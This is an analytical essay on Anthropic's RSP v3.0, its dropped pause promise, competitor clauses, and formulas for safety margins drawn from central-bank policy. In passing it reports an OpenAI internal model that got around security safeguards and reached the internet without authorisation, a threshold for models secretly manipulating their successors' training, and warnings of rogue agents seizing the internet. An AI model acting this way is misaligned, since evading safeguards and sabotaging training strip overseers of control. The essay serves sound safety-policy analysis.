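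The promise always had an exception, which grew broader over time, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. With several companies only months apart, this could easily happen. Anthropic would then have to put serious effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

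### What version 3.0 put in its place

In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest. It will keep at least its existing ASL-3 protections for models past its chemical and biological thresholds. If a model becomes capable of high-stakes sabotage, such as secretly manipulating how its successors are trained, Anthropic will publish details of the model's abilities and how the company monitors it.

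The industry recommendations are more demanding. At certain thresholds, developers should provide a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't become significantly more likely. They should also protect model weights against theft by governments. Anthropic previously presented some of these steps as its own obligations, but now promises only to promote them.

Version 3.0 also reversed how Anthropic's safeguards depend on competitors. As Williams and Freund explain, the company used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if others did not have similar ones. Now it starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. The two rules give the same result when every rival has strong protections, but when no company has strengthened its safeguards yet, only the old rule makes the stronger ones the default. Anthropic also promised to make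 a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if it can do so at a similar cost.

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company set for itself and describes as public but not binding. Some are specific enough to check, such as the goal of finding at least as many ways around its biological and chemical classifiers as all the outside participants combined in its bug bounty, which pays people for discovering flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, using an automated system. The company ran the comparison and judged the result itself.

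The last new element is the Risk Report. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and it also covers unreleased models if they add significant risk. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that rivals already pose similar dangers, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause in that situation.

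The new version also removed an intermediate threshold for AI research, which a model would have reached if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic would then have had to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It would probably have faced that decision before the one in November 2026.

### Anthropic's reasons and the critics

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its test results had been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to act. The US government had become more interested in competitiveness and growth than in safety. And some of the safeguards for later thresholds were probably more than any single company could put in place alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining those safeguards so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

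Karnofsky, who had helped develop conditional commitments and later joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0 and defended it. He argued that under the old rule, everyone involved in the risk assessment would be under pressure to find that the model was still below a threshold, because declaring it crossed could stop the company for years. He also thought that stopping alone on ambiguous evidence would look like a false alarm and make later warnings less believable. In his view, these policies were meant to make companies build safeguards and to give legislators something to copy, and a voluntary pause had never been a main aim.

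The point about incentives is a good one, because a company that would be hurt by a pause clearly has a stake in whether a model is judged to have crossed the threshold. But Anthropic could also have solved this by keeping the pause and letting an outside body make that judgment.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Williams and Freund report that many people had understood the pause as binding, that Anthropic did not correct them, and that some now have less confidence in its other commitments. Karnofsky accepts that the company was responsible for that impression. The written policy had always let Anthropic revise it, so the accusation is better supported by what the company let people believe than by the policy's text. The distrust persisted in November 2026, when a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared, just before Anthropic's shares began trading, that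 the company was not a safe AI lab, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

Williams and Freund were rather negative at first, mainly because a company that has promised to pause risks more public anger if it releases an unsafe model. They became more positive after studying the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other companies would weaken their own policies in response, and that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework". They also listed easy commitments Anthropic could have made whatever its competitors did, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval for releasing very capable models. Anthropic's three reasons don't explain why it left those out.

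### Time inconsistency

A promise can fail even if the person who made it was sincere and has learned nothing new. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, called this problem time inconsistency. A plan that is best when announced may no longer be best when the time comes to carry it out. In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain should announce that it will never pay for dams. But people build anyway, because they can foresee that protecting the houses will be the better choice once they are built.

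A developer with a rival can be in the same position. The invented payoffs below are for a developer that cares about both safety and its lead. Higher numbers are better, and the rival's payoffs are the same from its own side.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | 8 | 1 |
| Developer continues | 10 | 4 |

Suppose the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that a firm promise to pause would lead the rival to pause too. The expected value of making and keeping the promise is then 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1 = 5.9, compared with 4 if both continue, so the promise is the best plan when the developer announces it.

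When the threshold is reached, the rival has already chosen whether to pause. If the rival has paused, the developer gets 10 by continuing and 8 by pausing. If the rival has not paused, the developer gets 4 by continuing and 1 by pausing. Continuing is better in both cases. The rival can work this out in advance, so it does not believe the developer's promise to pause, and both developers continue and get 4.

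A penalty of more than 3 for breaking the promise would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival does. If the penalty applied to both developers, both would pause and get 8. Embarrassment is one penalty for breaking a promise, and it may have been enough to get Anthropic to build the ASL-3 safeguards, since it could do so without sacrificing too much, but a pause of several years would be a far greater sacrifice.

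The example does not fit Anthropic's history perfectly. In the example, the promise is worth making only if the rival is more than about 43% likely to follow, and Karnofsky doubts that other companies would ever have followed. If he is right, the 2023 promise was a poor plan from the beginning, and Anthropic was correcting a mistake by dropping it. But a company that had become less willing to make the sacrifices a pause requires would give much the same explanation. Outsiders cannot easily tell these motives apart, especially when the company drops the promise as its models approach the thresholds.

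### Clauses about competitors

A developer can avoid the worst outcome in the table, pausing alone, by making its promise depend on what rivals do. Under OpenAI's current framework, from 2025, the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the overall danger has changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The framework still calls for OpenAI to halt further development at the "Critical" level until it has worked out adequate safeguards.

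Google DeepMind's clause, also from 2025, is broader. The company recommends some safeguards for the industry as a whole, because they do little for society if only one company adopts them, and warns that its own adoption may depend on what others do. The clause includes no procedure like OpenAI's for announcing a change.

OpenAI's version is the easiest to hold the company to, because OpenAI can use the exception only after a rival has released something dangerous, and it must admit that it is doing so. Google DeepMind and Anthropic can wait for other developers from the start. Waiting is understandable when safeguards are expensive, but if every developer waits for the others, they can all follow their policies exactly without any of them stopping.

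### The central banks' answer

Kydland and Prescott also applied their argument to inflation. If a central bank promises 2% inflation and workers agree to wages on that basis, the bank can raise employment for a while by letting inflation reach 4%, because labour becomes cheaper than anyone planned. Workers learn to expect this and ask for bigger raises, so the country ends up with 4% inflation and no extra jobs.

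Many governments responded by taking control of interest rates away from politicians, who have the strongest reason to want a boom before an election. New Zealand passed a law in 1989 that made stable prices the central bank's main task. Since 1997, the British government has set the inflation target and the Bank of England has decided how to meet it. If inflation misses the target by more than a percentage point, the Bank's governor must explain why in an open letter. In the United States, Congress sets the Federal Reserve's goals, and the Fed's governors serve terms of up to 14 years.

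These arrangements seem to have helped. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers, 1993) found that countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation from 1955 to 1988, without slower growth or higher unemployment. This is only a correlation, and a public that hates inflation, as Germany's did, may choose both an independent central bank and low inflation. Legal independence was also not enough by itself in 1972, when Nixon pressured Burns.

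Independence protects an institution's goal more than its particular promises. The Federal Reserve and the Bank of England dropped their unemployment thresholds without asking anyone. But they could not remove the inflation target from their legal duties, and their officials do not lose money when they raise interest rates. Anthropic wrote its own goal, threshold and promise, can change all three, and loses revenue if it pauses. The Long-Term Benefit Trust is its nearest equivalent to an independent committee, but the policy gives the Trust only a limited role in deciding whether to go ahead.

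### What Anthropic paused in autumn 2026

Anthropic slowed down in some ways in autumn 2026, although its policy did not require it to. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns* reports his warning that large groups of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet, perhaps within six months. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, that democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of AI, and that the United States seek a safety agreement with China while keeping its export controls.

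Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes evaluators from several organisations who would work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessors. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and track measures such as how much AI research is done by AI. The first of these evaluators had begun work by late November. They can't order the company to stop, but they could make it harder for Anthropic to break a promise unnoticed.

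On November 30 Amodei announced further steps in a second essay. The table shows what they covered.

| Activity | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models | Paused until the classifiers against misuse improve |
| Pretraining of the next generation | Postponed from November to January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
| Using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors | Begins after a 14-day wait, as an experiment |
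| Sale of existing Claude models | Continues |
| Other AI research and development | Continues |

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei explaining that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time". The company wanted to better protect the new model's weights and make the model behave more reliably. Amodei stressed that no incident had caused the delay.

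The pause in releases is a separate measure. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the pause had already delayed some launches. Existing models stayed available (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees, including some of the senior people who build its models, to safety and security work. The staff moves may be the hardest of these steps to undo quickly.

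Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He continued to describe stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. This commitment is also conditional, but it depends on the company's own belief, so no outsider could establish that the condition had been met.

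Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates a much smaller effect. Using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, he found that the pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he suspects this is slightly too low. Research continues during the six weeks, so the later training run can use better methods and make up most of the lost time.

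Lifland expects more from the 14-day wait. If Anthropic kept to it throughout a rapid acceleration, he estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants Congress to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five. Lifland favours pausing AI research altogether, and his estimates are middle values from very wide ranges, so the ranking of the measures is more believable than the lengths of the delays.

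The 14-day offer annoyed people who think the danger is close. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found it so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. He assumes that six more generations of models might be enough for self-improvement to reach dangerous levels, so the two-week waits would total 84 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to the broader strategy of leading the field in order to raise its standards, arguing that this also encourages everyone else to go faster.

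It is also unclear how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Outsiders cannot rule that out, though the staff and the new evaluators would presumably notice. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), although other news may have moved the price.

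OpenAI is a clearer example of a developer reacting to a warning sign. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. The warning sign was a failure that had already happened. Anthropic acted without an incident, which is better in principle, but it chose the length of the delay and will decide for itself when to resume.

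More formal rules may follow. Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by January 15, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). The framework would extend Anthropic's policy, which has mostly dealt with individual models, to cover the speed of research.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed limits that every company could adopt, based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before any later training. Each developer would promise not to pass a given level until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve, which companies rarely share. A common measure would help with clauses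 about competitors, since each developer could see how close the others were. But pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a developer could make a model considerably more dangerous without getting any closer to the limit.

### Whether anyone can make a developer stop

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). It does not oblige anyone to stop. Amodei notes that it encourages evaluators like the ones Anthropic has let in. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Even if an auditor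 finds that a company has broken its own rules, the company can still change them.

American state laws do not fill the gap. California fines companies for violating their published frameworks, which is a penalty for breaking a promise, as in the payoff example. But $1 million per violation is very little to Anthropic, which had just raised $81 billion from its share sale. The law also gives companies a reason to write promises that they cannot clearly violate.

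The European Union comes closest to imposing an obligation. Companies that sign its Code of Practice agree to go ahead with a model only if they themselves judge the risks acceptable. Since August 2026, however, the European Commission has had the power under the AI Act to make a company restrict a model on the European market or withdraw it. That could keep a dangerous model from European customers, but it would not stop a company in California from training its next model.

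Williams and Freund had argued that if Anthropic could not pause alone, it should push harder for regulation that would bind everyone. Amodei (2026) now does so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asking Congress to require risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators and the longer waiting period. He also wants the government to be able to block both releases and internal training, including when a model reaches a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the promise Anthropic dropped in February, except that a government would enforce it and it would also apply to rivals. Lifland supports giving the government that power but does not think it would end the arguments about thresholds, because officials would have to rely on the same uncertain risk assessments as the companies.

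## How large a safety margin lag and error require

A company or government that decides when a developer must stop has to choose how far below the estimated threshold to act. The same short calculation applies to the central-bank and AI cases, although they differ in most details. It separates the part of the margin that covers delay from the part that covers error.

### The overshoot formula

Suppose that a single number describes a model's ability and that the developer acts when its tests put that number m points below the threshold. The tests overstate ability by e, so the true level at that point is m + e below the threshold. If ability grows by g points a year, the detection lag is d years and the response lag is r years, then:

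overshoot = g(d + r) − m − e

A negative result means the response came in time. If weak elicitation makes the tests understate ability, e is negative and the overshoot grows. Overestimating the danger threshold by 3 points also adds 3 points to the overshoot. From here on, e stands for both errors together.

Suppose the two errors are independent and follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero. If their standard deviations are s₁ and s₂, the combined standard deviation is s = √(s₁² + s₂²). The system overshoots whenever e is less than g(d + r) − m. A normal variable has a 5% chance of falling more than 1.645 standard deviations below its average, so a 5% chance of overshooting requires g(d + r) − m = −1.645s, or:

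m = g(d + r) + 1.645s

For example, suppose the Epoch Capabilities Index keeps rising at its recent pace of about 14 points a year, the total lag is six months, and s is 5 points.

- Lag: 14 × 0.5 = 7 points
- Error: 1.645 × 5 = 8.2 points
- Margin: 7 + 8.2 = 15.2 points
- Time: 15.2 / 14 = 1.09 years, or about 13 months of progress

To keep the risk of overshooting a threshold to one in twenty, the response would have to take effect 8.2 points below it on average, about seven months earlier than necessary. That risk applies to each threshold separately. With five independent thresholds, the chance of overshooting at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%.

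Measurement error alone would justify a smaller s. Epoch AI gives Claude Fable 5 a score of about 162, with a 90% interval of roughly 3 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 2. The rest of s has to come from uncertainty about the threshold. Nobody has measured where any danger begins on this index, but Anthropic's doubts about its biological weapons threshold give a rough idea. They began with Claude Opus 4, which scores 143, and still applied to Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 155. If that 12-point range were a 90% interval for the threshold, its standard deviation would be about 3.6 points. Combined with the measurement error, that would make s about 4.

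The true figure could easily be larger, since the doubts continued after Opus 4.6. The index is also a crude measure of capability in biology. Claude Sonnet 4 scores less than a point below Opus 4, yet Anthropic had no such doubts about it.

A six-month lag is probably optimistic too. Testing twice a year adds an average delay of three months, and Anthropic's first strong biological safeguards took at least seven months. With a ten-month lag, the margin rises to 19.9 points, or 17 months of progress. Better measurement would also help, since lowering s by one point reduces the margin as much as shortening the lag by six weeks.

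The normal distribution may understate the chance of a very large error. A developer that knew only the standard deviation could use Cantelli's inequality, which holds for a distribution of any shape. The multiplier on the standard deviation then rises from 1.645 to 4.36, and the margin in the first example becomes 29 points, or about two years of progress.

### If the pace doubles unnoticed

Suppose progress speeds up to 28 points a year while the developer keeps its margin of 15.2 points. Ability then grows by 28 × 0.5 = 14 points during the lag, and the system overshoots if e is below 14 − 15.2 = −1.2 points. That threshold is only 0.24 standard deviations below zero, so the chance of overshooting is about 40%.

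Something similar has already happened on a smaller scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on its index rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 afterwards. With a six-month lag and an s of 5, a developer that had planned for the old pace would have chosen a margin of 12.4 points. At the new pace, its chance of overshooting would have been about 18%. Even with data up to December 2025, the 90% interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

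Uncertainty about a steady pace matters much less. Epoch AI's 90% interval for the pace after the change is 13 to 18 points a year. Including that uncertainty in s raises the margin by only about 0.1 points, because the range is narrow and the lag is short. The danger is a change in the trend, which the interval does not cover.

Progress also comes in steps. Claude Fable 5.2's record score was 5 points above the previous record and about 6 above the trend that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June. That put it at the upper edge of the 90% range for a new leading model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cautioned that the score was "just one data point". Even if the trend has not changed, a 5-point step uses up a third of a 15-point margin before anyone can test the new model. A developer whose models improve in steps of that size would need a margin up to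 5 points larger.

### How the costs set the stopping point

The 5% limit is a choice, and the costs of acting too early and too late can justify it. Let p be the probability that the system will have crossed the threshold by the time a response begun now takes effect. If the developer acts and the system would not have crossed, it pays C_early, the cost of a false alarm. If it waits and the system crosses, the cost is C_late, the extra harm from being late. The expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × C_early, and the expected cost of waiting is p × C_late. They are equal when:

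p = C_early / (C_early + C_late)

The developer should act once p reaches that level. If being late is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the level is 1/20, or 5%. The table shows the margins for other ratios, again assuming 14 points a year, six months of lag and an s of 5.

| Cost of lateness relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance of crossing reaches | Margin in points | Months of progress |
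|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | 7.0 | 6 |
| 4 times | 20% | 11.2 | 10 |
| 19 times | 5% | 15.2 | 13 |
| 99 times | 1% | 18.6 | 16 |
| 999 times | 0.1% | 22.5 | 19 |

The margin grows slowly as the stakes rise. Two people who disagree about whether acting late is 19 or 99 times as bad as a false alarm would act only three months apart. The gap would be larger if they disagreed about whether s is 5 or 10. The lowest rows are the least reliable because they depend on how likely very large errors are.

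A company that bears all the harm from a false alarm but only part of the harm from lateness will choose too small a margin. If lateness harms society 19 times as much as a false alarm but harms the company only 4 times as much, the company will wait until the chance of crossing is 20%. Its margin will be 4 points too small even if it tests honestly and forecasts well.

Under this calculation, different responses should also start at different points. Suppose classifiers take seven months to build, tests add three months of detection lag, and acting too late is 19 times as bad as building the classifiers unnecessarily. Work on them should then start 19.9 points below the threshold. Withholding a finished model takes almost no time but sacrifices much more, so suppose that acting too late is only 4 times as bad as withholding it unnecessarily. The developer can then wait until 7.7 points below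 the threshold, about ten months later. A policy that triggers both steps at the same point will either start the classifiers too late or withhold the model too early.

This rule assumes the developer decides only once. A developer that can wait a month for another test should weigh the costs of that delay, and it may accept a slightly higher p if the test is likely to be informative. It has less reason to wait if the harm is irreversible.

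### False alarms and delay

Detecting a change of pace early enough is a problem in sequential detection, a branch of statistics that grew out of quality control in factories, where a machine can go out of adjustment at any time. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM. As Bourazas explains in lecture slides on the subject, a test that uses only the latest observation throws away recent history, while a running total can detect a small, lasting shift much faster. The total after observation n is:

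Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here xₙ is the latest observation and k is a reference value, usually halfway between the normal level and the level the test should detect. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit, h. At 14 points a year the index gains 3.5 points a quarter, and at twice that pace it gains 7, so k is 5.25. Suppose the gains in four quarters are 4, 8, 6 and 9 points, and h is 6. S is 0, 2.75, 3.5 and then 7.25, so the alarm sounds in the fourth quarter. The small gain in the first quarter does not count against the later ones, because S never goes below zero.

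A lower h gives earlier warnings but more false alarms. The table uses a standard approximation and assumes that random noise in each quarter's gain has a standard deviation of about 3 points.

| Alarm limit h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in detecting a doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3 years | 7 months |
| 6 points | 13 years | 12 months |
| 9 points | 45 years | 17 months |

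If the developer knows both the normal pace and the faster one, no other test with the same average time between false alarms has a shorter worst-case delay. To shorten the delay without more frequent false alarms, the developer needs less noisy or more frequent measurements. A 12-month delay is long because models gain 28 points in that time at the doubled pace. If they were within 28 points of the level at which the developer planned to act when the pace doubled, they would on average reach it before the alarm, while the developer was still using a margin meant for the slower pace.

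Experiments with AI data show the same trade-off. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, simulated models whose rate of progress suddenly doubled and fitted two joined lines to their benchmark scores. With moderate noise, and if every model sped up, the method detected the change within two to three months. But when the simulated pace had not changed, the method still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period covered. Raising the noise from half to four times the normal level made detection about four times slower.

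Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, and the method always detects a real doubling. With a false-alarm rate of 38%, an alarm raises that probability to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.38), or 23%. That justifies a closer look and perhaps a minor precaution, but hardly a long pause by itself. The paper similarly recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations and then looking for other evidence.

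Applied to real benchmark scores, the same method gave a pace after April 2024 that was 1.95 times the pace before. The rule required a factor of 2 to count a change as a detection, so a developer that had tied its response to this rule would not have responded.

### Brainard's case for smaller steps

Powell's advice to act cautiously when unsure of a policy's strength goes back to Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*. Suppose a central bank wants to lower inflation by G points. Each point on its interest rate lowers inflation by a, which has an average of ā and a standard deviation of σ. If the bank raises its rate by R, the average squared distance from its goal is (G − āR)² + σ²R². The second term grows with R, because a larger move has a less predictable effect. The best choice is:

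R = (G / ā) × 1 / (1 + (σ / ā)²)

If the bank wants to lower inflation by 2 points, and each point added to the interest rate lowers inflation by 0.5 points on average with a standard deviation of 0.25, it should raise the rate by 3.2 points. Without the uncertainty, it would raise the rate by 4. The bank leaves inflation 0.4 points too high on average to make the result more predictable. Powell, quoted by the Banque de France, compares this to taking a medicine of uncertain strength, where you would "start with a somewhat smaller dose."

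When the uncertainty is instead about the data, the bank can respond to its best estimate of the economy as if that estimate were certain, under the same squared-error scoring. But the best estimate is usually smaller than the noisy measurement. If half the variation in measured gaps is noise and the average gap is zero, a measured gap of 4% implies a best estimate of 2%. The San Francisco Fed (2005) therefore also treats poor data as a reason for a weaker response.

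Brainard's formula can also be applied to the size of a training run. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated how much three generations of Meta's Llama models improved with extra computing power. For a tenfold increase, the estimates imply gains equal to six to ten months of progress by the leading models. The standard deviation across the three is about a quarter of the average. If a developer had planned a tenfold increase to reach a target, the formula would reduce it only to about 8.7-fold.

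The adjustment is small because the formula penalizes a model that is too weak as much as one that is too strong. If the developer wants at most a 5% chance of exceeding its target, it has to multiply the planned increase, on a logarithmic scale, by 1 / (1 + 1.645 × 0.25), or 0.71. That allows only about a fivefold increase. Three families of older models are limited evidence for the exact numbers, but how the developer weighs overshooting against undershooting clearly matters more here than the uncertainty alone.

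Brainard's advice can also reverse. *The Implications of Uncertainty for Monetary Policy* (1999) recounts that Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, called the advice "extremely wise" but admitted that the result is not robust. In *Uncertainty and Optimal Policy Intensity in Fiscal and Incomes Policies*, Shupp (1976) used two simple models to show that uncertainty can call for stronger, weaker or unchanged action, depending on where the uncertainty lies and how the policymaker scores the results.

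Stronger action can be better when a problem may grow at an uncertain rate if left alone, because it leaves less of the problem to grow. It can also be better if the policy tends to work best when the problem is worst, or if doing too little does far more harm than doing too much. All three conditions could apply to safeguards, so a developer that is unsure whether its classifiers work should not install weaker ones for that reason.

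A developer should start building safeguards earlier if it is unsure how long they will take. Suppose the response lag in the first example has a standard deviation of three months. At 14 points a year, this adds an error of 3.5 points, so s becomes √(5² + 3.5²) = 6.1 and the margin rises from 15.2 to 17 points. Brainard's argument therefore supports smaller increases in scale, but uncertainty about the safeguards is a reason to build them sooner.

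### Responding to changes

A central bank can also try to rely less on limits it cannot measure. *Robust Monetary Policy Rules with Unknown Natural Rates* (Orphanides and Williams, 2002) starts from a version of the Taylor rule that uses the gap between unemployment and its natural rate. As in the earlier Taylor rule examples, an error in the natural rate leads directly to an error in the interest rate. A later version of the rule responds twice as strongly to slack, so misjudging the natural rate of unemployment causes twice as large an error in the interest rate.

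Their alternative is a difference rule:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + a(πₜ − π*) − b(uₜ − uₜ₋₁)

R, π and π* mean the same as in the Taylor rule, u is unemployment, the subscript t marks the quarter, and a and b set the strength of the response. The formula uses neither natural rate. Suppose a is 0.25, b is 1, inflation is 4% with a target of 2%, and unemployment has fallen from 6% to 5.5%. The bank raises its rate by 0.25 × 2 + 1 × 0.5, or one percentage point, without having to decide whether 5.5% unemployment is above or below the limit.

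The difference rule wastes information if the bank knows the natural rates well, and because it builds on last quarter's interest rate, it carries some past mistakes forward. But the natural rates are very uncertain. Orphanides and Williams cite 95% intervals 2 to 4 points wide for the natural rate of unemployment, even for models that assume it is constant or follows a fixed path. They conclude that a difference rule would have produced considerably better results in the 1970s. In the 1990s, when the natural rate was falling, the Federal Reserve seems to have followed a policy closer to their rule. If it had trusted its real-time estimates of the natural rate, it might have caused deflation.

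They also found that underestimating the errors in these estimates is significantly worse than overestimating them, so policymakers should act as if their uncertainty were greater than their best guess of it. The margin formula supports the same conclusion when acting late is very harmful. If a developer assumes that s is 5 when it is really 8, its chance of overshooting is 15% instead of 5%. If it assumes 8 when the true value is 5, the chance falls to 0.4% and the developer acts about four months earlier than necessary.

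For AI, the closest equivalent is a limit on pace. A developer could cap how much stronger each new model may be than the last one it has fully tested and protected, or how much its best models may improve in a year. It could tighten the cap when progress speeds up or when misuse and accidents increase. With a limit of 7 points a year and a six-month lag, a dangerous ability can grow by at most 3.5 points before the response takes effect, wherever the threshold lies. Enforcing the limit would also prevent the unnoticed doubling that raised the risk to 40%. Short waits do much less. At 14 points a year, Anthropic's 14-day wait offsets only about half a point of growth.

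A developer that limits its pace still needs a way to decide when to stop. At 7 points a year, ability rises by 21 points in three years, which is more than the margin in the first example. The difference rule avoids this kind of drift because a central bank following it keeps raising interest rates for as long as inflation is above target. A dangerous ability may cause no visible harm until someone uses it, so a developer cannot rely on accidents as a signal the way a central bank relies on inflation. Slower progress gives the developer more time to measure the danger and build safeguards, and it reduces the margin needed in points, but the developer still has to find out roughly where the threshold is.

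### The seven cases compared

The table applies the same terms to all seven cases. Their errors are in different units, so nobody can rank the cases by a single number. Several of the AI lags are also still open. The promise to pause is the hardest to fit into the formula. If a company can withdraw its promise before acting on it, the response lag has no upper limit and no margin is large enough.

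| Case | Detection lag | Response lag | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output gap, 1970s | About eight years from the productivity slowdown to the large correction of 1977 | Years of hesitation, then the time rates take to work | Slack overstated by more than 10 points in 1975 |
| Unemployment thresholds, 2012–2014 | About six weeks for British data | No rate rise at the threshold; the first came 21 months after new guidance in the US and 45 months after it in Britain | Unemployment within about 0.3 points in Britain; US natural rate later revised down by more than a point |
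| Wait for inflation, 2020–2022 | One month for inflation above 2%, almost nine for persistent inflation | Ten and a half months from the first signal to the first rise, then perhaps a year to work | Inflation mistaken for transitory; job growth understated by nearly 1.5 million |
| AI capability measures | About two months from test to publication for Mythos Preview | None, because the measure triggers no action by itself | Revisions from −57% to +55%; an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 |
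| Biological weapons threshold | At least nine months without a clear answer | At least seven months, and eleven more for contractors' conversations | Effect on novices anywhere from 0.74 to 2.62 times in one trial |
| AI research threshold | Almost four months, if models had crossed it by July 15, 2026 | Unknown; the policy requires safety projects but no stop | Pace estimated at 1.9 times the old one, or 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions |
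| Promise to pause | No test result ever set off the pause | No upper limit; Anthropic withdrew the promise after 29 months | Whether the company would keep its promise |

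## How far the comparison with central banks holds

After inflation overshot in 2022, the Federal Reserve could bring it down, study its mistake and write a new framework. A developer whose model had helped someone start a pandemic would not have the same chance to try again. Industries such as aviation learned safety gradually from accidents, and Stelling and colleagues point out that irreversible or global harm would remove that feedback.

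Many AI harms are reversible. If a model gives bad medical advice, the company can withdraw it and the damage stops growing, but no company can recall published weights or a released pathogen. The comparison with central banks therefore holds for some dangers, but it fails for most of the dangers in developers' thresholds.

### When advancing is a good way to learn

Economists have studied planners who move toward a tipping point without knowing where it is. Beyond that point, a system changes abruptly and permanently. *Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) models a climate policymaker who learns about the threshold each period from how the climate responds. If the planet warms by another tenth of a degree without tipping, the threshold must be above the new temperature. Even with feedback this quick, the possibility of tipping lowered the optimal peak temperature by up to 0.5°C.

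The Federal Reserve learned about the natural rate of unemployment in much the same way in the 2010s, by letting unemployment fall and watching inflation. This works only if the harm comes soon after crossing the threshold. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, drop that assumption. In their model, crossing the threshold starts a catastrophe that arrives after a random delay, and the planner observes only the arrival. So a catastrophe may already be on its way at any moment, and they call the probability of this the "legacy of the past".

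For a single advance the calculation is short. Let q be the chance, judged beforehand, that the advance crosses the threshold. Let T be the average delay and t the time since the advance. If no catastrophe has arrived yet:

legacy = q·e^(−t/T) / (1 − q + q·e^(−t/T))

The numerator is the chance that the advance crossed the threshold and the harm is still to come. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the advance never crossed the threshold. The table uses q = 20%.

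| Time since the advance, without harm | Average delay 6 months | Average delay 2 years | Average delay 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 8% | 16% | 19% |
| 1 year | 3% | 13% | 18% |
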